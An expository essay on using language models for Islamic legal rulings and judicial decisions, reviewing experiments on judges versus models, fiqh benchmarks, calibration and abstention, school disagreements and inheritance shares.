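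Al-Juwayni, an eleventh-century jurist, held that even a skilled scholar of legal theory could not issue fatwas without practical experience, because he might not fully understand the case before him. In the fourteenth century, al-Subki distinguished the theorist, who analyses the body of rulings, from the mufti, who applies them with attention to circumstances. Omran and colleagues conclude that LLMs can partly simulate the theorist's work but not the mufti's.

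### One question about fasting, two answers

A report in Abu Dawud's ninth-century hadith collection (no. 2387) is a standard illustration of fitting a rule to the person. An old man asked the Prophet whether a man may embrace his wife while fasting, and the Prophet allowed it. When a young man asked the same question, the Prophet forbade it. Many retellings, including one in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, describe kissing instead of embracing.

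Abu Dawud's report gives no reason for the difference, so jurists had to infer one. A kiss by itself does not break the fast, but intercourse during the day does, and a kiss is more likely to lead to it when the man is young. On this reading, age matters only as a sign of whether the man can control himself. Al-Nawawi accordingly wrote that the ruling depends on whether the kiss arouses desire, not on the man's age. An old man who is easily aroused should therefore refrain.

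An LLM that receives only the question can still give the sound general answer that a kiss does not break the fast, but that someone who may not be able to stop there should avoid it. The questioner then has to assess his own self-control at a moment when he has a motive to overrate it.

Prothom Alo concludes that a machine can read a sentence but not the person in front of it. The example supports a more limited conclusion, because a young man who included his age with the question would have given the chatbot the fact that distinguished the two cases. He might not have thought to include it, since people who do not know the reason for a ruling seldom know which facts it depends on.

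### Facts a questioner can supply

Whether a chatbot can obtain a fact depends on whether the questioner knows it and realises that it matters.

| Kind of fact | Example | How a mufti learns it | Whether a chatbot can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and obviously relevant | Which close relatives survive | The questioner mentions it | Yes |
| Known, but relevant for a reason the questioner has not learned | What a phrase means locally | The mufti asks | Only if the chatbot asks |
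| Visible but unmentioned | Age, distress, anger | The mufti notices | Seldom from typed text |
| Unknown to the questioner | How neighbours will react to the ruling | The mufti knows the community | Only so far as written sources describe it |

Some AI systems solve inheritance problems well when they have all the facts. Omran and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which leading models scored over 90% on multiple-choice inheritance problems, while openly available models adapted to Arabic mostly scored below 50%, partly because they misidentified the heirs. The test questions listed the relatives, but in practice a widower may not mention his late wife's son from an earlier marriage. Under the Quran's rule, a husband inherits half if his wife left no child and a quarter if she did, so the omission would double his share.

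At the other extreme is a story about Ibn Abbas, a Companion of the Prophet, in Ibn Abi Shayba's collection. A man asked him whether a murderer can repent, and he said no. His students were surprised, because he had always taught that a murderer can. He said the man looked angry and seemed to want to kill someone. They went after the man and found that Ibn Abbas was right. The man's question was about people who had already killed, and its wording gave no sign of why he was asking.

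### Whether a chatbot could ask first

Omran and colleagues use the term *passive contextual element* for the background to juristic reasoning, which includes the questioner's intention, social custom, social conditions and the consequences of a ruling. They argue that LLMs cannot reliably infer or evaluate any of these. The questioner could put this information into the prompt, but would already need to know what a mufti would consider.

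This is a convincing objection to a system that answers whatever a user types. Prothom Alo reports that the researcher Omar Amer tested two such systems, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with 30 religious questions on subjects from prayer to cryptocurrency. Most of the answers were incomplete or wrong, and he found large gaps in how they handled context. The models were probably old, since Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024.

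A chatbot can also ask questions before it answers, which would meet part of the objection, but Omran and colleagues do not discuss this. They consider retrieval and explanations of the model's reasoning, neither of which obtains facts about the questioner. Retrieval may even bring in the wrong context because, as they point out, a search of online sources favours busy websites over more authoritative ones. A ruling that suits the customs of the country where such a site operates could then reach a reader in a very different place.

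A fair comparison has to include the muftis who have long answered strangers by letter, on the radio and online, and who, like chatbots, cannot see the person asking. These muftis can ask a question in return or tell the person to see someone local, and a chatbot could do both.

Asking the questioner would work best for facts that the law books identify as conditions. A model that can produce the rule that kissing is discouraged for someone easily aroused can also produce a question about whether the questioner is. Asking would work less well for facts that no manual lists, such as the anger of Ibn Abbas's visitor. It also depends on the questioner being honest. Custom and consequences would remain hard to assess, because a person can describe a local habit without knowing how widespread it is.

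Researchers do not seem to have tested whether chatbots ask the questions that a mufti would. They could give actors a bare question to ask and a set of facts to reveal only if asked, then record whether the chatbot asks for the fact that matters and changes its ruling accordingly. The first two roles would come from the fasting report.

The objection is weaker for a mufti who uses AI in his own research. He can meet the questioner, establish the circumstances and then ask the model about a well-defined situation. He still has to check what his summary left out, because the model will treat the summary as the whole case.

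### A war-crimes appeal

Even with all the facts, a judge has to decide which of them should affect the outcome. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions of the materials. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways irrelevant to the legal issue, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a precedent. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would have more effect than the defendant's character.

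The professors were wrong. Sympathy strongly affected the judges' decisions and the precedent did not, although the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the judges with students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* and found the reverse pattern among the students. Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

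| Who decided | Did sympathy affect the decisions? | Did precedent affect them? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Strongly | No clear effect |
| 91 elite US law students | No clear effect | Strongly |
| GPT-4o | No | Strongly |

Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like a judge. In one prompt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote and they lightly edited, attributes this formalism to the model's "architecture". The experiment cannot show that architecture is the cause, because training or insufficiently persuasive prompts could produce the same behaviour.

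The human sample is only 31 judges, spread over four versions. About eight judges saw each version, so a single vote moves that version's result by more than 12 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak. A court may have good reasons to depart from a weak precedent, so GPT-4o's strong tendency to follow it is not clearly the better reading of the law.

### A car accident and two states' laws

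A second experiment, reported in *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann 2022), involved a more technical problem. Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident, which required determining whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a strict rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has an open standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the accident happened in Kansas but both parties lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming court would apply Kansas law, while a South Dakota court would normally apply Nebraska law.

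The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic. This time they found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Klerman and Spamann wrote in the abstract of a 2021 version that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) adds that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to decide by the older rule.

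Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, and the judges in 52%. There were only two possible laws, so a random choice would have been right about half the time.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge applying an open standard may be using the discretion it gives. That defence is less plausible under Wyoming's rule, which leaves little discretion. The judges' departures are also hard to describe as mercy towards a deserving party, since sympathy had no visible effect, although some judges may have wanted an injured person to receive full compensation.

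A judge with a similar problem has a reason to consult a current model, at least as a second opinion. But the experiment used one narrow question with a fairly clear answer, and GPT-5's perfect score does not show how it would handle conflicting precedents or disputed facts. Klerman and Spamann also published their experiment before GPT-5 came out, so it may have been in the model's training data.

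### Law and justice in 50,000 decisions

The largest of these comparisons, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), examined the tension between applying a rule and doing justice in the particular case. Its six experiments used short written cases and covered about 50,000 decisions by lay people, judges and other legal professionals, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

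People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist. These prompts worked better than similar ones had for Posner and Saran, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

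Precedents had little effect on the models in these experiments, although one strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. A possible explanation for the small effect is that a precedent changes little when it confirms a clear rule the model already follows.

The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. Consistency generally benefits litigants, since the result should not depend on which judge they get, but it is less welcome when the answer is wrong. If a hundred judges make different mistakes, appeals and later cases can expose some of them, whereas a hundred courts that consult the same model may all make the same mistake.

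The developers have since released newer versions of all three models, which may behave differently. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner offers an explanation that would apply to them too. He says LLMs learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasons that judges publish, without access to whatever else influenced the decision. For example, the judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about the law, although the defendant influenced their decisions. If Posner is right, lawyers should be cautious about using a model to predict how a judge will rule.

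### Answers that change with the wording

A sound answer should change when a material fact changes, but not when only the phrasing changes. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the instruction can affect the answer as much as the facts do. A mufti who asks a model what the law requires and then asks what would be fair may get two one-sided answers. Both can be useful, as opposing lawyers' briefs are, but the mufti still has to weigh them.

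The model's explanation is not a dependable safeguard. Omran and colleagues cite a survey of research on step-by-step reasoning, which found that the steps a model gives can shift after small changes to the prompt. Lou and Shin found that models do worse on badly framed legal questions, and in the medical benchmark, patients received less complete guidance than physicians on the same facts. These two findings also suggest that a model's output depends on how a question is presented, but neither shows how often rephrasing a question reverses a ruling.

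Scholars can check this for their own questions by asking several versions in separate chats, so that one answer does not influence the next. For the fasting question, a mufti could try these:

1. A man of 75 asks whether he may kiss his wife while fasting, and says that he can easily control himself.
2. The same man asks, but says that his wife thinks it is forbidden and he is sure she is mistaken.
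3. A man of 22 asks, and says that he finds it hard to stop at a kiss.

The first two answers should agree and the third should be stricter. If the second differs from the first, the model has responded to the man's confidence or to the family quarrel. A single trial of each version proves little, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Even after ten identical answers, the model could still, at 95% confidence, give a different answer about 26% of the time.

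### Fidelity to the law or failure of judgement

Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025) quotes the newspaper columnist Jason Willick, who thought the war-crimes experiment could show either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or their "superior wisdom".

The case for fallibility rests on equal treatment. Researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy describe experiments in which judges were more likely to find a jail's strip-search policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew that their ruling would apply to every inmate, so the plaintiff's character should not have affected it. Religious law also condemns such partiality. Leviticus forbids judges to favour either the poor or the great, and the Quran requires believers to uphold justice whether a person is rich or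 poor. A model unaffected by a defendant's charm meets this standard of impartiality.

The opposing argument goes back at least to Aristotle, who observed that laws are general and lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so someone must correct the law where its generality produces a bad result. Posner and Saran similarly consider it a strength that judges are willing to depart from rules when following them would have bad moral or social consequences. They argue that since GPT-4o decided much as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

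That inference is too quick. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness but worse at ignoring a defendant's character. The sympathetic facts in the war-crimes experiment were also legally irrelevant by design, so GPT-4o's lack of response to them is easier to defend than the failure Katz and Zamir found, where models did not balance law and justice even though the two genuinely conflicted.

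Judges can also respond to a hard case without bending the law. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says she follows binding law even when she dislikes the result. But she may add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. Experiments that record only who wins cannot detect this kind of judgement, in people or in models.

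Indifference to personal circumstances is more worrying in a fatwa than in a lawsuit. When a court bends a rule for one party, it usually does so at the other's expense, but a sick woman who asks whether she must fast has no opponent. The Quran also lets the sick make up missed days later, so a mufti who overlooked her illness would misapply the rule. None of the three experiments with LLMs tested religious rulings, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would weigh her illness correctly once she mentioned it.

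## Reporting doubt and disagreement, and declining to answer

Scholars seldom have time to check every answer, so they need to know which ones to check. They can rely more on a source that marks its doubtful answers than on an equally accurate one that presents everything with the same assurance. Karnatak and colleagues treat visible limits as a condition of trustworthiness.

### What marking doubt adds to accuracy

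Suppose a system answers 100 legal questions and gets 80 right. If it instead declines 25 of them, including 15 that it would have got wrong, it is right on 70 of the remaining 75, or 93%, even though its ability to answer legal questions has not improved. Its user loses 10 correct answers, avoids 15 wrong ones, and learns which 25 questions to research by hand.

*Abstention* means declining to answer when the grounds are insufficient. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

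Calibration is not enough by itself. If the system in the example gave all 100 answers a confidence of 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell which answers to check. If it gave 93% to the 75 safer answers and 40% to the other 25, it would be just as well calibrated and far more useful.

How much confidence an answer needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost k, and declining be worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when

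p − k(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > k / (1 + k)

If giving a wrong appeal deadline does four times as much harm as giving the right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. The rule works only if the system's confidence figures are calibrated.

Many tests of language models encourage guessing because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or a refusal. A guess therefore never scores worse than declining to answer. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who attribute the persistence of hallucinations to this incentive in both training and testing.

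### Certain and probable grounds in Islamic law

Muslim jurists grade evidence as certain (*qat'i*) or probable (*zanni*). They grade a text's transmission separately from its meaning, which gives four combinations.

| Transmission | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Certain | The Quran gives a husband half the estate if his wife left no child |
| Certain | Probable | The Quran tells a divorced woman to wait three *quru'*, which can mean menstrual periods or the intervals between them |
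| Probable | Certain | A hadith sets the alms due on five camels at one sheep |
| Probable | Probable | A hadith says there is no prayer without the Quran's opening chapter, which may mean that the prayer is invalid or only that it is deficient |

The Hanafi school calls a duty *fard* if it rests on certain evidence and *wajib* if it rests on probable evidence, while the other schools generally treat the two words as synonyms. An answer that translates both as "obligatory" loses the Hanafi distinction. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models report the rulings of the four Sunni schools, and acknowledges that its scoring ignored such differences in terminology.

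A juristic grade cannot be expressed as a percentage, because nobody can count how often rulings based on probable evidence match what God intended. Statistical calibration applies only to claims that somebody can check, such as what the Maliki books say. An answer may therefore have to report both doubt about the law itself and doubt about the system's account of what a particular school holds. For example, there can be excellent evidence that the schools disagree even when a model's account of one of them is poorly supported.

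*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts the models' failures into six categories. Each category pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure, and the paper derives criteria for testing each one. The features of fiqh it draws on include grades of certainty.

Jurists also respect scholars who decline to answer. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gained half of knowledge. According to a well-known report, Malik, the eighth-century jurist after whom the Maliki school is named, answered "I do not know" to 32 of the 48 questions people once asked him. The Talmud advises people to teach their tongues to say the same words, and it leaves some of its own disputes open with the term *teiku*, "let it stand". Under the 1983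 Code of Catholic canon law, a law does not bind where there is doubt about the law itself.

### A disputed ruling and a faithful answer

Suppose a man in London asks whether he may hold a funeral prayer for his mother, who died and was buried in Lahore. The Prophet once led such a prayer for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died abroad. Atif and colleagues use this question as a sample entry and take the schools' positions from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference work.

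| School | Position on funeral prayer for an absent person | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi and Maliki | Not prescribed | The prayer for the Negus was a privilege of the Prophet alone |
| Shafi'i and Hanbali | Prescribed | Two authentic hadiths establish it, and anyone who calls it a privilege must bring evidence |

Both sides accept that the Prophet prayed for the Negus. They disagree about whether other people may follow his example, so further research into the chain of transmission would not settle the matter.

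A faithful answer would state that common ground, attribute each position to its schools and give the reasons. It would also mention differences within a school that affect the questioner. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali, approved the prayer only for someone who had died where nobody had prayed over them, as he thought the Negus had. The mother in Lahore almost certainly had a funeral, so in his view her son should not repeat the prayer in London. Finally, the answer should make clear that it leaves open which school the man follows and what his mosque practises.

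Answering "Islam permits it" or "Islam forbids it" would misreport the law, although each answer is close to the view of two schools. "Scholars differ" would be true but would give the man almost nothing to act on.

### Tests of what models know about the schools

Atif and colleagues asked 120 questions about worship and family matters in both Arabic and English, and asked for the ruling of each of four schools separately, which gave 960 pairs of questions and answers. GPT-4o was the most accurate of six models in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct and another 38% partly correct. It was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings but only 37% of Maliki ones, perhaps because the web contains more Hanafi material.

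GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell to 28% in Arabic, although the source was in Arabic and the English questions were translations. A Hanafi mufti consulting Arabic sources for the Maliki position would have been using the model where it was weakest.

GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers from the encyclopedia's text and marked every model's answers, including its own. People reviewed the reference answers and a sample of the marks, which reduces but does not remove the risk of circularity.

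*LLMs and Islamic Fiqh* (2025) tested GPT-4 and ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, on questions from Maliki sources. GPT-4 did consistently better, but both models struggled with rulings that depend on context, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

Newer models score higher. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with multiple-choice questions in Arabic. On 3,200 questions about fiqh, scores ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5 to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing a ruling from four options is easier than producing one, so these scores are not comparable with those of Atif and colleagues. On questions that compared schools, the best score was only 77%, and models repeatedly gave one school's ruling when the question had named another.

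Abdelaal and colleagues also asked 800 questions to which all four options were correct, each according to a different school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. The published statistics are not quite consistent. A 35.6% share of 800 answers would be far too high to be chance, yet only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 models.

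A model whose answers are spread evenly across the four schools would give a Maliki the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time, though Abdelaal and colleagues treat an even spread as a sign that a model is unbiased. Mixing schools can also produce an act that no school accepts. Bleeding breaks ablution in Hanafi law, and touching the skin of an unrelated person of the opposite sex breaks it in Shafi'i law. Someone who has bled and touched such a person, and who excuses each by the other school's rule, prays without a valid ablution in either school.

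A model that always gave Shafi'i rulings and labelled them as Shafi'i would be safer, because a Maliki would know to look elsewhere. The test could not detect such labelling because it required a single letter as the answer. *Ansari* (2026), a report by the developers of an Islamic assistant that searches texts before answering, claims first place for the assistant on the same test, with 94.2% overall. The report also discloses that the assistant leans towards the Shafi'i school, and this disclosure is more useful to a mufti than the ranking.

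*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 open questions drawn from 38 legal texts of seven schools. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct. That figure is an average across 13 tasks, so a task with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, GPT-5's score is 77%.

The differences between tasks are more informative than either average. GPT-5 gave fully correct answers to 78% of the questions about the reason for a ruling, but to only 47% of those that required a list of its conditions. A reader might easily take a sound explanation of a ruling as evidence that the list of conditions is sound too.

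Researchers test models separately on inheritance because its rules are so definite. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) traced the models' mistakes to misunderstood family situations, misapplied rules and gaps in knowledge. *MAWARITH* (2026) goes beyond multiple choice and, according to the benchmark comparison in *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), requires a structured chain of reasoning. Even with such definite rules, an answer can depend on the school of law. If a man dies leaving a grandfather and brothers, Abu Hanifa excludes the brothers, while the other three schools let them share.

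### Tests of whether models decline

To test abstention, Atif and colleagues selected 12 of their questions and told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, warning that the models would otherwise go to jail. A stricter prompt added that the user would be fined and imprisoned for the model's mistakes.

Under the milder threat, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. Under the stricter threat, Fanar, a Qatari model, declined 84% in Arabic and 4% in English. Gemini had been less accurate in Arabic, with 26% of its answers fully correct against 41% in English, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in how often it declined. The language of the question seems to have affected how often these models declined more than how accurately they could answer.

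There were only 48 questions in each language, 12 for each of four schools, and Gemini answered about five of the Arabic ones. Nearly all of those answers were right. Under the milder threat, GPT-4o answered every question in English and was wrong about 45% of the time.

The newer models that Elmahjub and colleagues tested hardly ever declined to answer. In its best-scoring run, GPT-5 declined one of 718 questions and gave wrong or incomplete answers to 164.

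The same test included 83 questions about whether an author cites another jurist, and whom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently on these questions when the prompt included sample answers, and the result shows how well-placed caution can help.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83 questions | Declined | Correct | Contained invented or false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sample answers | 12 | 30 | 28 |
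| With sample answers | 22 | 29 | 20 |

With the samples, the model declined ten more questions and gave eight fewer fabricated answers and only one fewer correct answer. The samples may have affected more than its readiness to decline. They did not make it cautious on every type of question, however. It declined none of the 34 questions that asked for the conditions of a ruling, and 16 of its answers contained false or invented content.

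A question can also contain a mistake, and a good source should correct it. Elmahjub and colleagues tested models on 51 such questions. One assumed that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. The source text lists six, but Llama 4 Maverick gave eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only 4 of the 51 false assumptions, while GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, accepted 44. A mufti who is unsure of another school's doctrine should therefore avoid including a guess in the question.

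*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) rated six chatbots from 1 to 5 and found that they wrote fluently about Islam but differed in how they handled uncertainty. Several gave simplified or overconfident answers on points where jurists recognise disagreement, so fluent prose does not indicate that a question is settled.

### When the right precedent is missing

Courts need the same caution about precedents. Demir's October 2026 test of US case law, described earlier, included questions that omitted the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Demir counted citing a wrong holding separately from declining when the correct one was listed, because a model that always declined would never make the first error.

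| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| d1-ultra | 41% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev, which like d1-ultra is a decision model, made the fewest wrong choices, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

Decision models return probabilities, so users can decide how cautious to be. A firm can treat an answer as doubtful when the probability of "none of these" passes 20%, or wait until it passes 60%. When one question offered the right holding and another did not, the four decision models gave "none of these" a higher probability on the second question 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The text-writing models gave only their choice, so their users could not adjust the threshold.

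Developers can also train a model to be calibrated. Demir started with Qwen3-8B, a small model that a firm could run on its own computers. Its stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Demir then trained it on Jev's probabilities, without an answer key, and the gap fell to 2.5 points. The trained model was still right only 64% of the time, so a well-calibrated model can still often be wrong.

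### The cost of declining too often

One objection to abstention is that a system can avoid all mistakes by refusing to answer, which makes it useless. The refusals in the pilot by Taranukhin and Shwartz were useless, and the 2024 results for Ask Practical Law AI showed that a system can refuse often and still give poor answers to the remaining questions.

Religious and secular law also recognise a duty to answer. According to a hadith recorded by al-Tirmidhi, anyone who is asked about something he knows and conceals it will be bridled with fire. Under France's Civil Code, a judge can be prosecuted for refusing to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent or obscure. A research tool has no such duty, but when it declines a question, it leaves that question to a judge or mufti who may have to decide it.

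Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. When Demir used a decision model as a second check on Gemini's answers, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was there but a person had to look anyway, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is k times as costly as an unnecessary review, the combination is better when

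9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0, which gives k > about 1.1

A wrong citation in a court filing can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review takes a few minutes, so k is surely well above 1.1. But a system can also be too cautious. When Demir set k at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, although it sent more than half of the questions to a person. Nobody has measured k for legal research, and it must differ between a first draft and an appeal brief. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should set the level of caution because they bear the risk. They can do so only if vendors publish both error rates.

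Many refusals could also be partial. A system with high confidence in its answer on the Shafi'i position and low confidence on the Maliki one can give the first and refer the reader to a Maliki manual for the second. Elmahjub and colleagues describe a Saudi "Fatwa Robot" that works only from fatwas scholars have already verified and connects the user to a live scholar when a question falls outside them. Users whose questions the robot declines may wait longer, but they can still get an answer.

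### Who decides which disagreements count

Before a system can report disagreement, somebody has to choose which jurists' views it includes. The question of whether rain allows people at home to combine two daily prayers shows how much that choice affects the report. Ibn Rushd, a twelfth-century Maliki judge who compiled jurists' disagreements, records that al-Shafi'i allowed it for both the daytime and evening prayers, while Malik allowed it only for the evening prayers. Abu Hanifa rejected combining prayers except during the pilgrimage. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama allowed it for the evening prayers and reported two views within his school on the daytime ones.

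An answer with these four positions would look complete to most Sunni readers. But Twelver Shia jurists allow people to combine the prayers without rain or any other excuse, so their followers have little reason to ask the question.

The tests also cover only some schools of Islamic law. Atif and colleagues include only the four Sunni schools, as do Abdelaal and colleagues, who plan to add Shia law. Elmahjub and colleagues add the Twelver and Zaydi Shia schools and the Zahiri school, but not the Ibadi school, which is the main school in Oman. The Amman Message, which Muslim scholars from many countries endorsed in 2005, recognises all eight. A model could therefore get a perfect score on any of these tests and still omit a school that a broad body of scholars accepts.

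Elmahjub and colleagues took more books from the larger Sunni schools partly because fewer Shia and Zahiri works exist in digital form. Developers who train models on digital text face the same shortage, so if a model doesn't mention a school's view, that is little evidence that the school has none.

Other tests leave even less room for disagreement. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Islamic finance, scores an answer by how closely it matches one reference fatwa in its ruling, justification and conditions, so an answer that follows another qualified jurist could lose marks. This scoring is reasonable for a bank whose own board issued the reference fatwa, but not for a mufti who wants to know the range of opinion.

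Jurists do not treat a recorded opinion as legitimate if it contradicts a clear text or an established consensus, though they sometimes disagree about whether a consensus exists. A fatwa council can therefore reasonably restrict its chatbot to one school or to its own approved positions, provided that users know about the restriction. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Malaysian scholars similarly recommend that an AI system either name the tradition it follows or present answers from several.

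Scholars have another reason to want the excluded opinions. According to the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, minority views are recorded even though the law follows the majority because a later court may want to rely on one. A research tool that shows only the prevailing view hides that option from a posek with an unusual case, who would notice the omission only if they already knew of the minority view.

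## Trusting an answer and trusting the process that produced it

According to a hadith in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, a judge who does his best earns two rewards if he rules correctly and one if he rules wrongly. The hadith separates the judge's work from its result, and a scholar can likewise separate an AI's answer from the process that produced it. The scholar can examine the answer's sources, its fit to the facts and the doubts it reports without knowing how the software arrived at it. The process matters most when a scholar cannot check the answer, or wants to accept many future answers without checking each one.

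### What "process" refers to

People who want to trust an AI system's process may mean different things by "process". The *computation* is the arithmetic the model uses to select each word. The *stated reasons* are the explanation in the answer, along with any working text the model generated first. The *surrounding procedure* is whatever developers and users add around the model, such as a search of approved texts, a calculator, a second model that checks the first, or a scholar who reads the draft.

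A model's explanation can be sound even when the process that produced its answer is not. For example, a model can give a textbook explanation for an answer that depended on a hint in the question. A careful procedure can catch a mistake that the explanation hid.

Seeing a language model's computation would not help much by itself, because a full record of the arithmetic behind one sentence about inheritance would contain billions of numbers without any reference to heirs. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, instead defines a process as opaque to people who cannot both access and survey every step of its justification. By this test, a language model's division of an estate can be opaque even if a clerk's working on paper for the same division is not.

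### Two estates and a missing rule

Suppose a man dies leaving a wife, his mother and a son. In the order set out in KINS's *Islamic Inheritance Faraid Complete Guide Quran Hadith Examples* (2026), the family pays for the funeral, then his debts, then any bequests up to the limit of a third, and divides what remains. Because he left a child, the Quran gives his wife an eighth and his mother a sixth. The son is a *residuary* heir, who takes whatever the fixed shares leave:

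1 − 1/8 − 1/6 = 17/24

Twelver Shia law produces the same fractions, although it limits a widow's rights in land.

Now suppose a woman dies leaving a husband and two full sisters, and no other close relatives. The husband's fixed share is a half and the sisters' is two-thirds, which together exceed the estate:

1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6

According to early reports, the caliph Umar faced an estate like this one. Whether he paid the husband or the sisters first, too little would remain for the other. Some of the Companions advised him to reduce every share in proportion, and he did. The four Sunni schools follow him and call this reduction *awl*. They compare the heirs to creditors whose debtor cannot pay in full. If the fixed shares add up to S, each heir's share s becomes s/S, so the husband receives 3/7 and the sisters 4/7.

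Ibn Abbas disagreed, arguing that God, who can count the grains of sand, would not have assigned shares that add up to more than the whole. Twelver jurists adopt his view and deduct the entire shortfall from the sisters' share. They point out that the Quran sets a lower share for a husband, a wife or a mother in some circumstances, but no such minimum for daughters and sisters, who take part of the remainder when they have a brother.

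For an estate of 84,000, the methods give these results:

| Method | Husband | Two sisters together | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares with no check on the total | 42,000 | 56,000 | 98,000 |
| Sunni schools | 36,000 | 48,000 | 84,000 |
| Twelver Shia law | 42,000 | 42,000 | 84,000 |

Legal sources support both solutions. Egypt's inheritance law of 1943 reduces all fixed shares in proportion, whereas Iran's Civil Code takes the shortfall from the shares of full and paternal siblings. IILS's *Shia law General principles*, a set of notes from an Indian law college, works through the Sunni calculation for the same family with a mother added. The shares then total 8/6, so the husband gets 3/8, the sisters 4/8 and the mother 1/8.

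Adding the mother has a larger effect in Iran. Under the code, as translated in Iran Data Portal's *Inheritance Law*, parents are in the first category of blood relatives and sisters are in the second, and anyone in a higher category excludes those below. The sisters therefore inherit nothing, the husband takes half and the mother takes the rest. A program whose only rule was to give the sisters the remainder would divide this estate incorrectly.

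Suppose one inheritance program assigns the fixed shares and gives any surplus to the son, and a second program also checks whether the shares exceed the estate. Both give the right answer for a man who leaves a wife, mother and son, so that answer can't show which program produced it. But a mufti who can read the rules will notice that the first program lacks the check before any family loses money. Knowing the process can reveal where a system will fail, which is hard to learn from correct answers alone.

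### Reliabilism

Philosophers have long debated whether a belief's justification comes from the process that produced it. Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, proposed in 1979, is the best-known theory that says it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as perception or good reasoning, rather than guesswork or wishful thinking. Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it must be well above half.

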